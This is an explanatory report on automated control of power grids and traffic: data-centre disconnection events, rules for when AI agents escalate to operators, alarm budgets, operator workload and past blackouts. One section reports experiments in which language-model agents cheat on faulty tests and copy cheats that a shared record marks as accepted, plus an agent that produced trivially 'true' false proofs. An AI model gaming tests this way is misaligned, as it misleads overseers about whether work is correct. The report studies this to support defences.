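On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how circuit breakers disconnected the line and then automatically reconnected it several times, a common practice because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. The relays cleared each fault in less than 0.07 seconds, but each time the local voltage dropped to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

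Data centres use batteries to get through voltage dips, and many return to grid power almost immediately. Some also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until staff reconnect them by hand. In one incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts the total loss of demand at about 1,500 MW, from about 70 data centres. Frequency rose only slightly, to 60.047 hertz, but operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage.

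The relays, the automatic reconnection and the dip counters all worked as designed. A commentary in POWER Magazine points out that a data centre's own event log does not record the trouble on the grid as a problem. Grid planners could miss it too, because an N-1 simulation of losing that line would have shown nothing wrong if it left out the customers' equipment.

About 40 data centres disconnected in a similar event in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, recorded its largest such loss of demand, about 3,800 MW. After another line failed, data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group, using 1,099 MW, to disconnect about a minute later. (The two figures add up to more than the total, perhaps because some demand had already returned.) *Dominion Load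 Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that frequency reached 60.092 hertz and that PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. Nobody lost power as a result, but the event shows how one wave of disconnections can set off another.

Regulators had begun to act before the 2026 event. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) contains a draft Level 3 alert, NERC's most serious kind, for publication on 4 May. In it, NERC asks planners to collect each data centre's protection settings and study which single faults could disconnect many data centres at once. Grid companies must report their progress but face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

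The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) went further on 16 July, six days before the largest loss. Its *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) orders NERC to file enforceable standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. The draft standards would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

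This first set of standards will not specify which voltage dips a data centre must ride through without disconnecting. PJM expects that requirement in 2027. The Texas regulator had already approved ride-through rules by July 2026, according to *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026).

### When the grid and the roads affect each other

Traffic agents can move electrical load around a city by routing electric cars. Suppose a closed motorway brings 20 extra cars to a charging station at about the same time. At 150 kW each, they add 3 MW to a local transformer that has only 2 MW to spare. A grid agent cuts the power of every charger by a third, so each car takes 50% longer to charge and the queue spills onto the road. A traffic agent detects the queue and gives that road more green time, which brings more cars to the station. Each agent works as designed, but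 neither receives the measurement that would reveal the feedback loop.

Traffic control also depends on the grid, because signals need electricity. Without power, a junction cannot even fall back on flashing lights unless it has a battery. If a grid agent disconnects a district to save the rest of the grid, it may slow the ambulances there and the crews sent to restore the supply. Load shedding usually disconnects whole circuits, so keeping one set of signals on means keeping the neighbourhood around it on too. Installing batteries at the most important junctions would probably be simpler.

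### Language-model agents that copy each other's cheating

Language-model agents can also influence each other through what they read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the faulty test.

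When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

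A warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than afterwards. Among agents that received the warning, 20 per cent cheated when the record gave the cheat no label, and 82 per cent did when it marked the cheat as accepted. The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also start cheating on their own. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a study in which one agent found a way to make unproved mathematical claims trivially true. The system automatically added that agent's false proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them. It is less clear how strong such effects are outside experiments. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent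 Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that, in one real case, the agents that found a shared message board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

Little of this applies to inverters or signal controllers, which exchange numbers rather than worked examples. The Californian agents that review more than 500 outage requests a night are closer to Vaid's setting. If such agents could read past approvals, and one approval had skipped part of the N-1 study, later agents might treat the omission as acceptable. This risk is plausible, but Vaid tested only programming problems, and the percentages could be very different for grid studies. A separate program can also rerun the power-flow calculation before anyone marks the work as accepted, a defence that the faulty tests lacked. Starting each task with a new agent should help too. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again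 on a new problem in the same conversation, but most of this effect disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

### Testing a whole fleet

*The German 50.2 Hz problem*, by the engineering consultancy DNV, treats the solar case as a reason to test the whole system as well as its components. A network company can start by listing how many megawatts will respond at each frequency, voltage, price and time of day. Comparing the 9,000 MW that would respond at 50.2 hertz with the reserve of 3,000 MW would have exposed the German problem without any simulation. This data is hard to get. ENTSO-E found that records of small solar installations were scattered, and usually only a data centre's owner and suppliers know its settings.

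The next step is to simulate many controllers together, with realistic measurement delays and a mix of manufacturers, and to add more until the system becomes unstable. The test should go well beyond the number in service today, because in the gain example there is little warning before the fifth controller. It should also include rare disturbances, such as three voltage dips in a minute, and run until every device has reconnected, to capture the rebound. Where charging and traffic signals depend on each other, the two networks should be simulated together. Testers should also count how many agents would escalate to the same operator at once, and consider an attacker who deliberately makes devices switch together.

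Any large software update or retraining changes the fleet, so the tests have to be repeated. For language-model agents, testers can plant an accepted violation in the shared record and measure how many agents copy it.

Simulations can still omit important behaviour. According to NERC, planning studies had not predicted the data-centre losses, so in its alert it asks grid companies to install fault recorders that capture how these sites respond to disturbances. Small faults happen often, and comparing each recorded response with the simulated one would show whether the model is reliable before a large fault occurs.

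## When an agent should hand a decision to a human operator

Even thorough tests of a whole fleet will miss some situations, so an agent also needs a rule for when to call an operator. If it calls too rarely, it will act alone in the situations it handles worst. Too many calls take time operators need for other work, and an urgent call may wait behind trivial ones.

### What should trigger an escalation

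The most obvious reason for an agent to hand over a decision is low confidence that its action will work. An agent that simulates its options can check this directly, and should hand over if no candidate action removes an overload. A learned agent has to estimate how likely its action is to work, and that estimate is useful only if it is calibrated.

An agent has reason to hand over a decision when its uncertainty comes from unfamiliar conditions, but not when it comes from chance events. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) separates these two kinds of uncertainty in a simulated local grid. Several versions of a neural network each predict the range of costs that could follow an action. If they all predict a cost between 10 and 50, the outcome depends on chance events such as passing clouds, which an operator can't predict any better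 than the agent can. But if one version predicts 10 to 12 and another 48 to 50, at least one must be wrong, probably because the training data contained few similar cases. A single overall measure of uncertainty would not distinguish these two situations. Extra reserve is a sensible response to the first, while the second is a reason to stop relying on the agent.

When the versions disagree by more than a set threshold, Zhang's system hands control to a slower, more cautious optimisation program instead of a person. This makes sense if a decision is due within seconds. However, the program depends on a model of the network, so a false measurement or damage missing from the model could cause it to make bad decisions too. The system should at least notify an operator of the switch.

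Engineers can also compare the results of different methods, such as a learned forecast and a statistical one. If the results differ, the agent has good reason to hand the decision to an operator. Matching results are only weak evidence of safety, because both methods may rely on the same faulty data. Before the June 2024 blackout in south-east Europe, for example, any two programs using Montenegro's incomplete grid model would both have reported no problem.

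The operating envelope gives a trigger that does not depend on the agent's own judgement. Its limits might be a temperature between −10 and 38°C, no more than two lines out of service, and no important measurement older than a minute. A short program can check all three and catch an agent that is confident but wrong. It should alert the operator when a forecast shows the grid approaching a limit, because an alert after the grid has crossed it may leave no time to act. It should also alert the operator when data is missing. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a use case from the EU project AI4REALNET in which the assistant alerts the operator when data limitations prevent full autonomy.

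Finally, an operator should decide on any action that is irreversible or would cut off customers, however confident the agent is. An operator can usually close a line that was opened by mistake within minutes, but nobody can undo the harm to a patient whose breathing machine lost power, or to a repair crew working on a line when the agent re-energised it.

### Weighing the loss against the operator's time

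Machine-learning researchers study this choice under the name "learning to defer". Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together. A classifier makes predictions, and a "rejector" decides whether the classifier or a human expert should handle each case. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) assigns a cost to each choice:

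cost of asking = expert's error + penalty for asking

cost of not asking = classifier's error + its own penalty

The rejector, which determines whether the agent or the operator makes a decision, should choose whichever has the lower expected loss. The agent's uncertainty alone is therefore not enough reason to hand over. If the agent and the operator would each be right 60 per cent of the time, asking the operator adds the penalty for handing over without making the decision more likely to be right.

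Errors on a grid vary enormously in size, so it helps to put the rule in money:

escalate if L(agent) − L(operator) > c

Here L is the expected loss if the agent or the operator decides, and c is the loss from diverting the operator's attention, including other work the operator leaves undone meanwhile.

Suppose a wrong decision would cause a local blackout costing €5 million. The agent gets such cases wrong once in 500 times and the operator once in 2,000, so handing over cuts the expected loss from €10,000 to €2,500. If ten minutes of the operator's attention costs €2,000, that €7,500 saving justifies handing over the decision. If the worst outcome were a needless redispatch costing €500,000, the operator would save only €750, and the agent should act alone. The agent is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so a fixed confidence threshold would wrongly treat them the same.

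The agent can also collect more information before it decides. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, treats the choice to "act, observe or ask" as an open control problem. The right choice depends on how much effort another observation takes, how likely it is to settle the question, how reversible the action is and what happens if the agent is wrong. A grid agent can run the full AC equations or request a fresh reading in seconds, so it should normally do this before taking ten minutes of an operator's time.

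Estimating the losses is harder than comparing them. Developers need to know what operators would have decided in each kind of case, and what the right decision was. *Sample Efficient Learning* lists the shortage of such data as one of the main obstacles. Finding an accurate pair of classifier and rejector is also difficult. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Should Predict?* that this is NP-hard even if both are simple linear rules and a perfect pair exists, so no known method is guaranteed to find one quickly for large problems. They also offer an approximation that worked well on their test data.

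Most of this research treats each case separately, but in a control room the same few people must handle all the cases. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds limits on how much work each expert can take. Suppose operators have time for four cases in an evening, and the agent finds ten in which they could prevent losses of €1,000, €2,000 and so on up to €10,000. The agent should hand over only the four most valuable, so a case must be worth more than €6,000 to justify a call, regardless of what operators are paid. In practice, the agent must decide on early cases without knowing which will come later, so it has to reserve some of the operators' time.

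### Whether there is time to ask

An operator can prevent a loss only by finishing before it happens:

detection + queueing + decision + action ≤ time left

Some invented but plausible figures, in minutes, show how the condition works.

| Situation | Detection | Queueing | Decision | Action | Total | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the evening peak, losing one line would overload another | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 40 | 90 |
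| A line is overloaded and will trip | 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 17 | 15 |
| A crash on the ring road will soon block side streets | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 15 | 20 |

The agent should escalate the first and third cases, but in the second it has to act and inform the operator afterwards. If nobody else were waiting, the second case would take only 12 minutes and an operator could handle it. Whether an alarm is worth sending can therefore depend on how busy the operators are, and one that is useful on a quiet night can be useless during a storm.

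Waits grow faster than the number of cases. If each case takes an operator 10 minutes on average and three arrive per hour at random times, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 10 minutes. With five an hour, the average wait is 50 minutes, and the operator would reach only the first case in the table in time. Grid faults also tend to come in clusters, which makes the waits longer.

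Computer security teams also face too many alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes risk-based alerting, in which software adds up small signs of trouble for each user or machine and alerts an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. Those who use this method report far fewer alerts in their documentation, but there is little independent evaluation. A grid agent could do the same for each substation and send the operator one case instead of 15 alarms.

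Because an operator may not answer in time, each escalation should state a deadline and what the agent will do if it passes. The default should preferably be something easy to undo that buys time, such as charging a battery. The value of calling then depends on q, the chance of an answer before the deadline:

escalate if q × (L(agent) − L(operator)) > c

In the €5 million example, the call is worth making if q is above 27 per cent. This assumes that the agent loses nothing by waiting. If the overload gets worse every minute, the cost of the delay should be added to the right-hand side.

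### The 2021 competition with an attention budget

RTE and its research partners built a limit on operators' attention into the 2021 edition of L2RPN, the contest for grid agents. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. The contest had about 100 participants. In the final test, each agent had to run part of a standard test grid through 24 separate weeks, in five-minute steps, while a simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day for two to eight hours.

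At any step, the agent could send an alarm naming one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used one unit of an attention budget, which regained 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in quick succession, but then had to wait about 16 hours to send another.

An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and ideally 35. Marot and colleagues reasoned that an operator needs more than 10 minutes to study a problem, and that a warning more than an hour ahead is too unselective. If the agent avoided a blackout all week, it received an alarm score of 100. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. For a blackout with a valid alarm m minutes beforehand, the paper gives the score as

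100 × (1 − |35 − m| ÷ 25) × area factor

where the area factor is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the total, and the cost of operating the grid determined the rest.

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Valid alarms naming the right area (inferred from the scores) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
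| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

The third row is an inference because Marot and colleagues list the alarms' scores but not the areas they named. The scores do not fit the printed formula. An alarm 40 minutes before a blackout scored 64, but the formula gives 80 for the right area and about 53 for a wrong one. Squaring the fraction gives 100 × (1 − (5 ÷ 25)²) × 0.67, or 64, for a wrong area. The squared version fits all nine valid alarms and implies that only one named the right area, whereas guessing among three areas would have produced about three correct answers. An operator who relied on these alarms would usually have started looking in the wrong place, although nine alarms are too few to show that the agents did worse than chance.

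The winner also sent an alarm before each of its other three blackouts, but only 10 minutes ahead, one step too late to count. The alarms were late because the agent first searched for sequences of up to four actions and sent an alarm only if none of them relieved an existing overload. This method did avoid many needless calls. Such late alarms often followed an attack on a major high-voltage line, after which the grid collapsed within minutes.

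The runner-up reacted to overloads more readily and sometimes ran out of budget. In one January week, it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before a blackout, which was too early to count, and it had too little budget left to send another. The winner got through the same evening with four actions and kept the grid running until about an hour and a half before the end of the week. It still had enough budget to send a valid alarm 20 minutes before the grid failed.

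The winning agent averaged 0.63 alarms a day, so it must have sent roughly 80 in total, of which five gave valid warning of a blackout. Some of the others may have marked real dangers that the agent then avoided. The rules penalised false alarms only through the budget. They also gave a well-timed alarm before a blackout the same alarm score as no blackout at all, so an agent might have gained from causing a blackout timed to follow its alarm. Marot and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none.

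No operator took part in the contest, and alarms did not affect the simulated grid. The results therefore show how well agents can predict their own failures under a budget, but not whether a person would have prevented any of the blackouts.

### Why better agents are harder to predict

Marot and colleagues also tested two simple alarm rules on a passive agent, which never acted, and an active one, which simulated many remedies and chose among them. Neither agent completed any of the 24 test scenarios, so each scenario had one failure for the rules to predict. The first rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, and raised an alarm if the predicted overload was large enough.

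| Valid alarms in 24 failures | Passive agent | Active agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overload rule | 14 | 10 |
| Overload rule plus simulated line losses | 21 | 13 |

The passive agent's failures have a simple cause. A line goes out, another overloads and nobody responds. The active agent can often fix such an overload, so the rule wastes its budget on overloads that the agent is about to clear. The active agent's remaining failures have more complicated causes.

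*Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast in nearly 40,000 simulated failures. When an agent did nothing, 56 per cent of its failures belonged to a group marked by disconnected and overloaded lines. For two agents that rearranged substations, about 60 per cent belonged to a group in which the grid was far from its original layout. An alarm system tuned to one version of an agent may therefore miss the next version's failures, so developers should measure the alarm's accuracy again after every upgrade to the agent.

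### What later work has achieved

The 2023 edition of the L2RPN (Learning to Run a Power Network) competition required agents to send an alert if they expected to be unable to handle a line failure in the next hour. Nobody can predict when lightning will strike a line, but an agent can simulate what would happen if it did. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winning company, Artelys, reports that its agent scored 61 for these alerts, compared with 49 for the runner-up. The runner-up did better on both operating cost and renewable energy, so the alerts decided first place. Artelys does not report how many alerts were correct.

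Lehna and colleagues trained a separate program to predict an agent's failure 5, 15 or 25 minutes ahead. It distinguished failures from survivals with 87 per cent accuracy, and was equally accurate on a second set of scenarios that were not in its training data. Five minutes before a failure, it usually gave failure a high probability. At 25 minutes, it still gave the grid an average 38 per cent chance of surviving, because a sudden line loss can make a grid that looks healthy fail.

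Half of the test cases were failures, so the 87 per cent figure would mean less in a control room, where failures are rarer. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 tense moments lead to a failure, and the program is right 87 per cent of the time whether or not a failure follows. It would send about 9 correct warnings and 129 false ones. The 2021 budget would not allow an agent that many alarms in three months.

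Agents could not have avoided 4,057 of the failures. In each, the opponent had cut a single line, and the remaining lines could not carry enough power to the consumers behind it. The simulator did not allow agents to disconnect consumers, so a blackout followed in less than 15 minutes. A real operator could have cut off some consumers to keep power on for the rest, and an agent should hand that kind of decision to a human.

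AI4REALNET has since designed a fuller exchange between agent and operator, which *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes for congestion. The software flags a situation that needs attention, then recommends a remedy with its predicted effect and a level of confidence. The operator can accept the remedy, ask for an explanation, or look for another. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) found that TenneT's GridOptions still lacked measures of uncertainty and reliability.

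The project has been building such measures. CORDIS reports that the project's work up to September 2025 included conformal prediction, neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty, better failure prediction, 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. It also describes how the partners would measure operators' workload and trust, but gives no results. According to Bessa (2026) in *AINETUS*, the project's open-source grid assistant has functions for predicting agents' failures and uncertainty. The partners planned to combine the assistant's components at RTE in April 2026, and the project runs until March 2027.

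The 2026 contest no longer scored agents on whether they warned an operator. Krame Kadurha and colleagues report that operating cost counted for 80 per cent of the score and low-carbon energy for the other 20 per cent. Their controller failed in 19 of 208 weeks, and the contest did not measure whether it could have called for help in any of them. Agents have become much better at running simulated grids since 2021, but there is far less published evidence that they have become better at deciding when to ask for help.

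### The Iberian blackout against the clock

More than 50 million people lost power on 28 April 2025, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The timeline below takes its second-by-second timings from ENTSO-E's final report and its account of the morning from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. It shows when an AI agent could usefully have called an operator, although no AI agent was involved.

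| Time | Event | Time until the next event | Time for a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 09:00 | Voltage in Spain becomes more variable | 90 minutes | Yes |
| 10:30 | First significant voltage swings | About 2 hours | Yes |
| 12:32 | About 58% of shunt reactor capacity is connected | Under a minute | Hardly |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada | 19 seconds | No |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz | 1 second | No |
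| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces | 2 seconds | No |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 2 seconds | No |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected | – | No |

The last stages were so fast because each disconnection helped cause the next. Many of the generators had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down. When they disconnected, the voltage rose and pushed others past the level at which their protection cut them off. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, while Portugal allowed 420. Spain's higher limit left little margin below the cut-off level.

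Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* lists which voltage controls are manual and which are automatic. Operators switch shunt reactors and lines and change transformer settings by hand, while generators and some converter stations adjust reactive power automatically. But ENTSO-E found that Spain's wind and solar plants did not respond to voltage, and that some conventional plants did not provide the expected support. This left operators using manual controls for a problem that ended in seconds.

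Two hours earlier, an agent could have warned that voltage was unusually variable and that little automatic control was available, but the right response would not have been obvious. The grid also oscillated that morning, and during the oscillations voltage fell so low that operators had to disconnect reactors. The standard measures against the oscillations worked but raised the voltage, which at first stayed within its permitted range. An agent that alerted operators to every swing would have interrupted them when they were already busy, and nobody can say whether an earlier warning would have prevented the blackout.

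Calling an operator after 12:32:57 would have been pointless because, even with instant detection and no queue, 24 seconds is too short to study the problem and switch equipment by hand. People have to decide earlier, through standing instructions. Operators and engineers can set the voltage at which reactors should connect automatically. ENTSO-E recommends updating the automatic emergency schemes to deal with fast voltage changes.

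### Which actions need approval

A network company can use the same considerations to decide in advance how much authority an agent has over each type of action: how soon the action must happen, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether an operator would notice the mistake in time to undo it. The allocation below is one reasonable answer, though each company would set its own limits for each entry. If an agent detects unfamiliar inputs or leaves its operating envelope, it should move one level towards human control, as long as an operator has time to respond.

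Cutting off customers appears at both ends of the table. Only a preset automatic scheme is fast enough when frequency is collapsing, but people should decide who loses power when a shortage is still hours away. "Automatic with notice" means that the agent acts at once and tells the operator what it changed, so the operator does not plan the next step using outdated information about the network.

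| Authority | On the grid | On the roads | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Clearing a short circuit; AGC adjustments; preset load shedding at low frequency | Adjusting green times within bounds; flashing lights after a controller fault | Waiting would do more harm than an occasional error, or errors are small and soon corrected |
| Automatic with notice | Connecting reactors at a preset voltage; activating balancing energy; curtailing wind power up to a cap | Clearing a path for an ambulance; starting a stored plan for a familiar type of crash | The action is urgent or routine and easy to reverse, but it affects the operator's next decision |
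| Approval first | Opening a line; splitting a substation; a large redispatch | Diverting traffic through another district; using an untested signal plan | There are usually minutes to spare, and a mistake can spread or stay hidden |
| Human only | Choosing which districts lose power in a planned cut; re-energising a line after repair work; changing protection settings | Closing a tunnel; choosing evacuation routes; changing yellow or all-red times | A mistake could kill people or weaken the safeguards against other mistakes |

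## What operators can do when an agent asks for help

Handing a decision to a person helps only if that person can make it well in the time left. An operator who has spent the afternoon watching an agent work normally may find this difficult.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore has to do the hardest work with the least practice. People who no longer control a system also lose track of its condition and gradually lose the skill to run it, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

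Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who gets an urgent call from an agent doesn't have that time. The examples in the previous section allowed 5 to 15 minutes for a decision, and an operator who hasn't been following the system could spend all of that catching up.

Operators' skills also fade. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of monitoring, former experts may perform like beginners, yet they will usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong.

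People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If an agent keeps a line within its limit by discharging a battery, the line looks normal until the battery is empty.

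Operators may trust an agent's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a study in which physicians changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestions, and another in which judges ignored helpful advice on bail. It also cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance. Swissgrid's operators, who at first hardly used their company's balancing tool, are an example of under-reliance.

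### Tests with operators

Few researchers have tested these effects on people who run grids. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) evaluated ACAT, an early neural network that recommends remedies when an N-1 simulation shows a problem. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* reports on one pilot participant, a research engineer with a doctorate and experience at several power companies. He solved problems on a simulated grid with and without ACAT, in trials of about ten minutes, and never saw the same scenario twice in one day.

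*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how an operator would handle such a problem. The simulation shows that losing one line would cut the voltage at a substation to 80 per cent of its normal value, and the operations manual allows 15 minutes to correct this. The operator finds no equipment nearby that could raise the voltage. The nearest generator is switched off but available, so the operator asks its owner to start it. If the simulated voltage is still below 92 per cent and no other generator is close enough, the operator cuts off some consumers.

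The participant was slightly slower with ACAT, though the difference was not statistically significant. His heart-rate data suggested a slightly higher mental load, and he often disregarded the recommendations. ACAT identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name, so he would have had to translate each recommendation. Some of its remedies also departed from normal operating practice. A test with one participant can't show how operators in general would respond, but it did reveal the naming problem.

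TenneT's GridOptions did better in an easier test. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) covers all eight senior operators who used the tool. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, and they scored 90 per cent on average. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The eight operators' trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100. The study received funding from AI4REALNET.

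Three of the eight then used the tool more freely and rated its usability at 92 out of 100 and their workload at zero. The team had picked two of the three because they had done very well in the first test. The workload rating probably reflects the exercise more than the demands of a busy evening in the control room. None of the tasks included a poor suggestion from the tool, so the study doesn't show whether operators would have caught one.

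Larger experiments have used participants who were not working operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant run by 92 volunteers with an average age of 25, mostly with backgrounds in chemical engineering. They formed four equal groups with different levels of support, one with an AI adviser. In another control-room experiment, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) found that participants who trusted the AI more reacted faster and had a lower pulse. This is only a correlation, and reacting faster helps only if the advice is right.

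### Alarm floods

An agent's call for help joins all the other alarms in the control room. The usual limits on alarms come from two process-industry documents, the standard ISA-18.2 and the guide EEMUA 191, whose fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both to define an alarm flood as a period when alarms come faster than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

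Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compared EEMUA's recommendations with typical figures from industry.

| Measure | EEMUA recommendation | Power industry |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 2,000 |
| Alarms still active at any time | 9 | 65 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 350 |

The recommended 144 alarms a day is one every ten minutes, while the power industry's 2,000 a day is about 14, so even its average rate was above the flood threshold. At the peak, a new alarm arrived every 1.7 seconds. These figures are 15 years old, and many companies have probably improved since. A more recent table in *Alarm management by numbers*, an article from the control-system maker Emerson, gives a looser target of under 288 alarms a day, with floods taking up less than 1 per cent of the time.

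Even EEMUA's rate would be far too high for calls from an agent. An operator can deal with many ordinary alarms in seconds, but cases that each take ten minutes to study would fill the whole shift if one arrived every ten minutes. The 2021 L2RPN competition's attention budget, which refilled by 1.5 alarms a day, is a more realistic starting point.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Operators can also fail to act because no alarm comes. At 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, stalled while processing an alarm and produced no more. Most of the control system kept collecting correct measurements, and nothing alerted the operators that the alarms had stopped.

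At 14:41 the main server running the alarm software failed. Its programs moved automatically to a backup server, but the alarm program was still stalled, and 13 minutes later the backup failed too. Both failures triggered automatic messages to the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. They didn't tell the control room about the failures or check with the operators whether the restart had fixed the alarms, which it had not. While both servers were down, the operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to update instead of the usual one to three.

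Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines short-circuited on overgrown trees and disconnected. They were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency limits, so there was no overload to warn anyone. As each line failed, more power moved onto the remaining ones.

Outsiders noticed more than FirstEnergy did. At 14:32 a neighbouring company phoned to report that one of the shared lines had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no record of this and dismissed the report. A nuclear power plant called about voltage problems, and two regional grid coordinators called about possible overloads. At one of these coordinators, MISO, an analyst had turned off the automatic trigger for the program that estimates the state of the grid to fix an error, and had gone to lunch without turning it back on.

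FirstEnergy's operators took about an hour and a half to suspect that their alarms had failed. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) notes that if they had known, they could have asked MISO and neighbouring companies to watch the grid more closely. By 15:46 the only remedy left was probably to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, but nobody tried this, and it may already have been too late. At 16:06 the loss of another line started a cascade that left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

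Bainbridge had recommended "alarms on alarms" twenty years earlier. In a simple version, the alarm system sends a test signal every minute, and a separate device sounds if the signal doesn't arrive. An agent needs the same check. If a good agent asks for help only once a week, operators won't suspect a failure when it is silent for an afternoon. The less often an agent asks for help, the longer its failure could go unnoticed.

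### The backlog in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic signals. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a confirmation request to remote staff, who respond to requests from cars in unusual situations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

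Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused its service in the area and directed the cars to pull over and park. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

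Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or staff, but invented figures show how quickly such a backlog can grow. If each case takes three minutes, one operator clears 20 an hour and five operators clear 100. If 300 requests arrive every hour, then

growth in backlog = 300 − 5 × (60 ÷ 3) = 200 an hour

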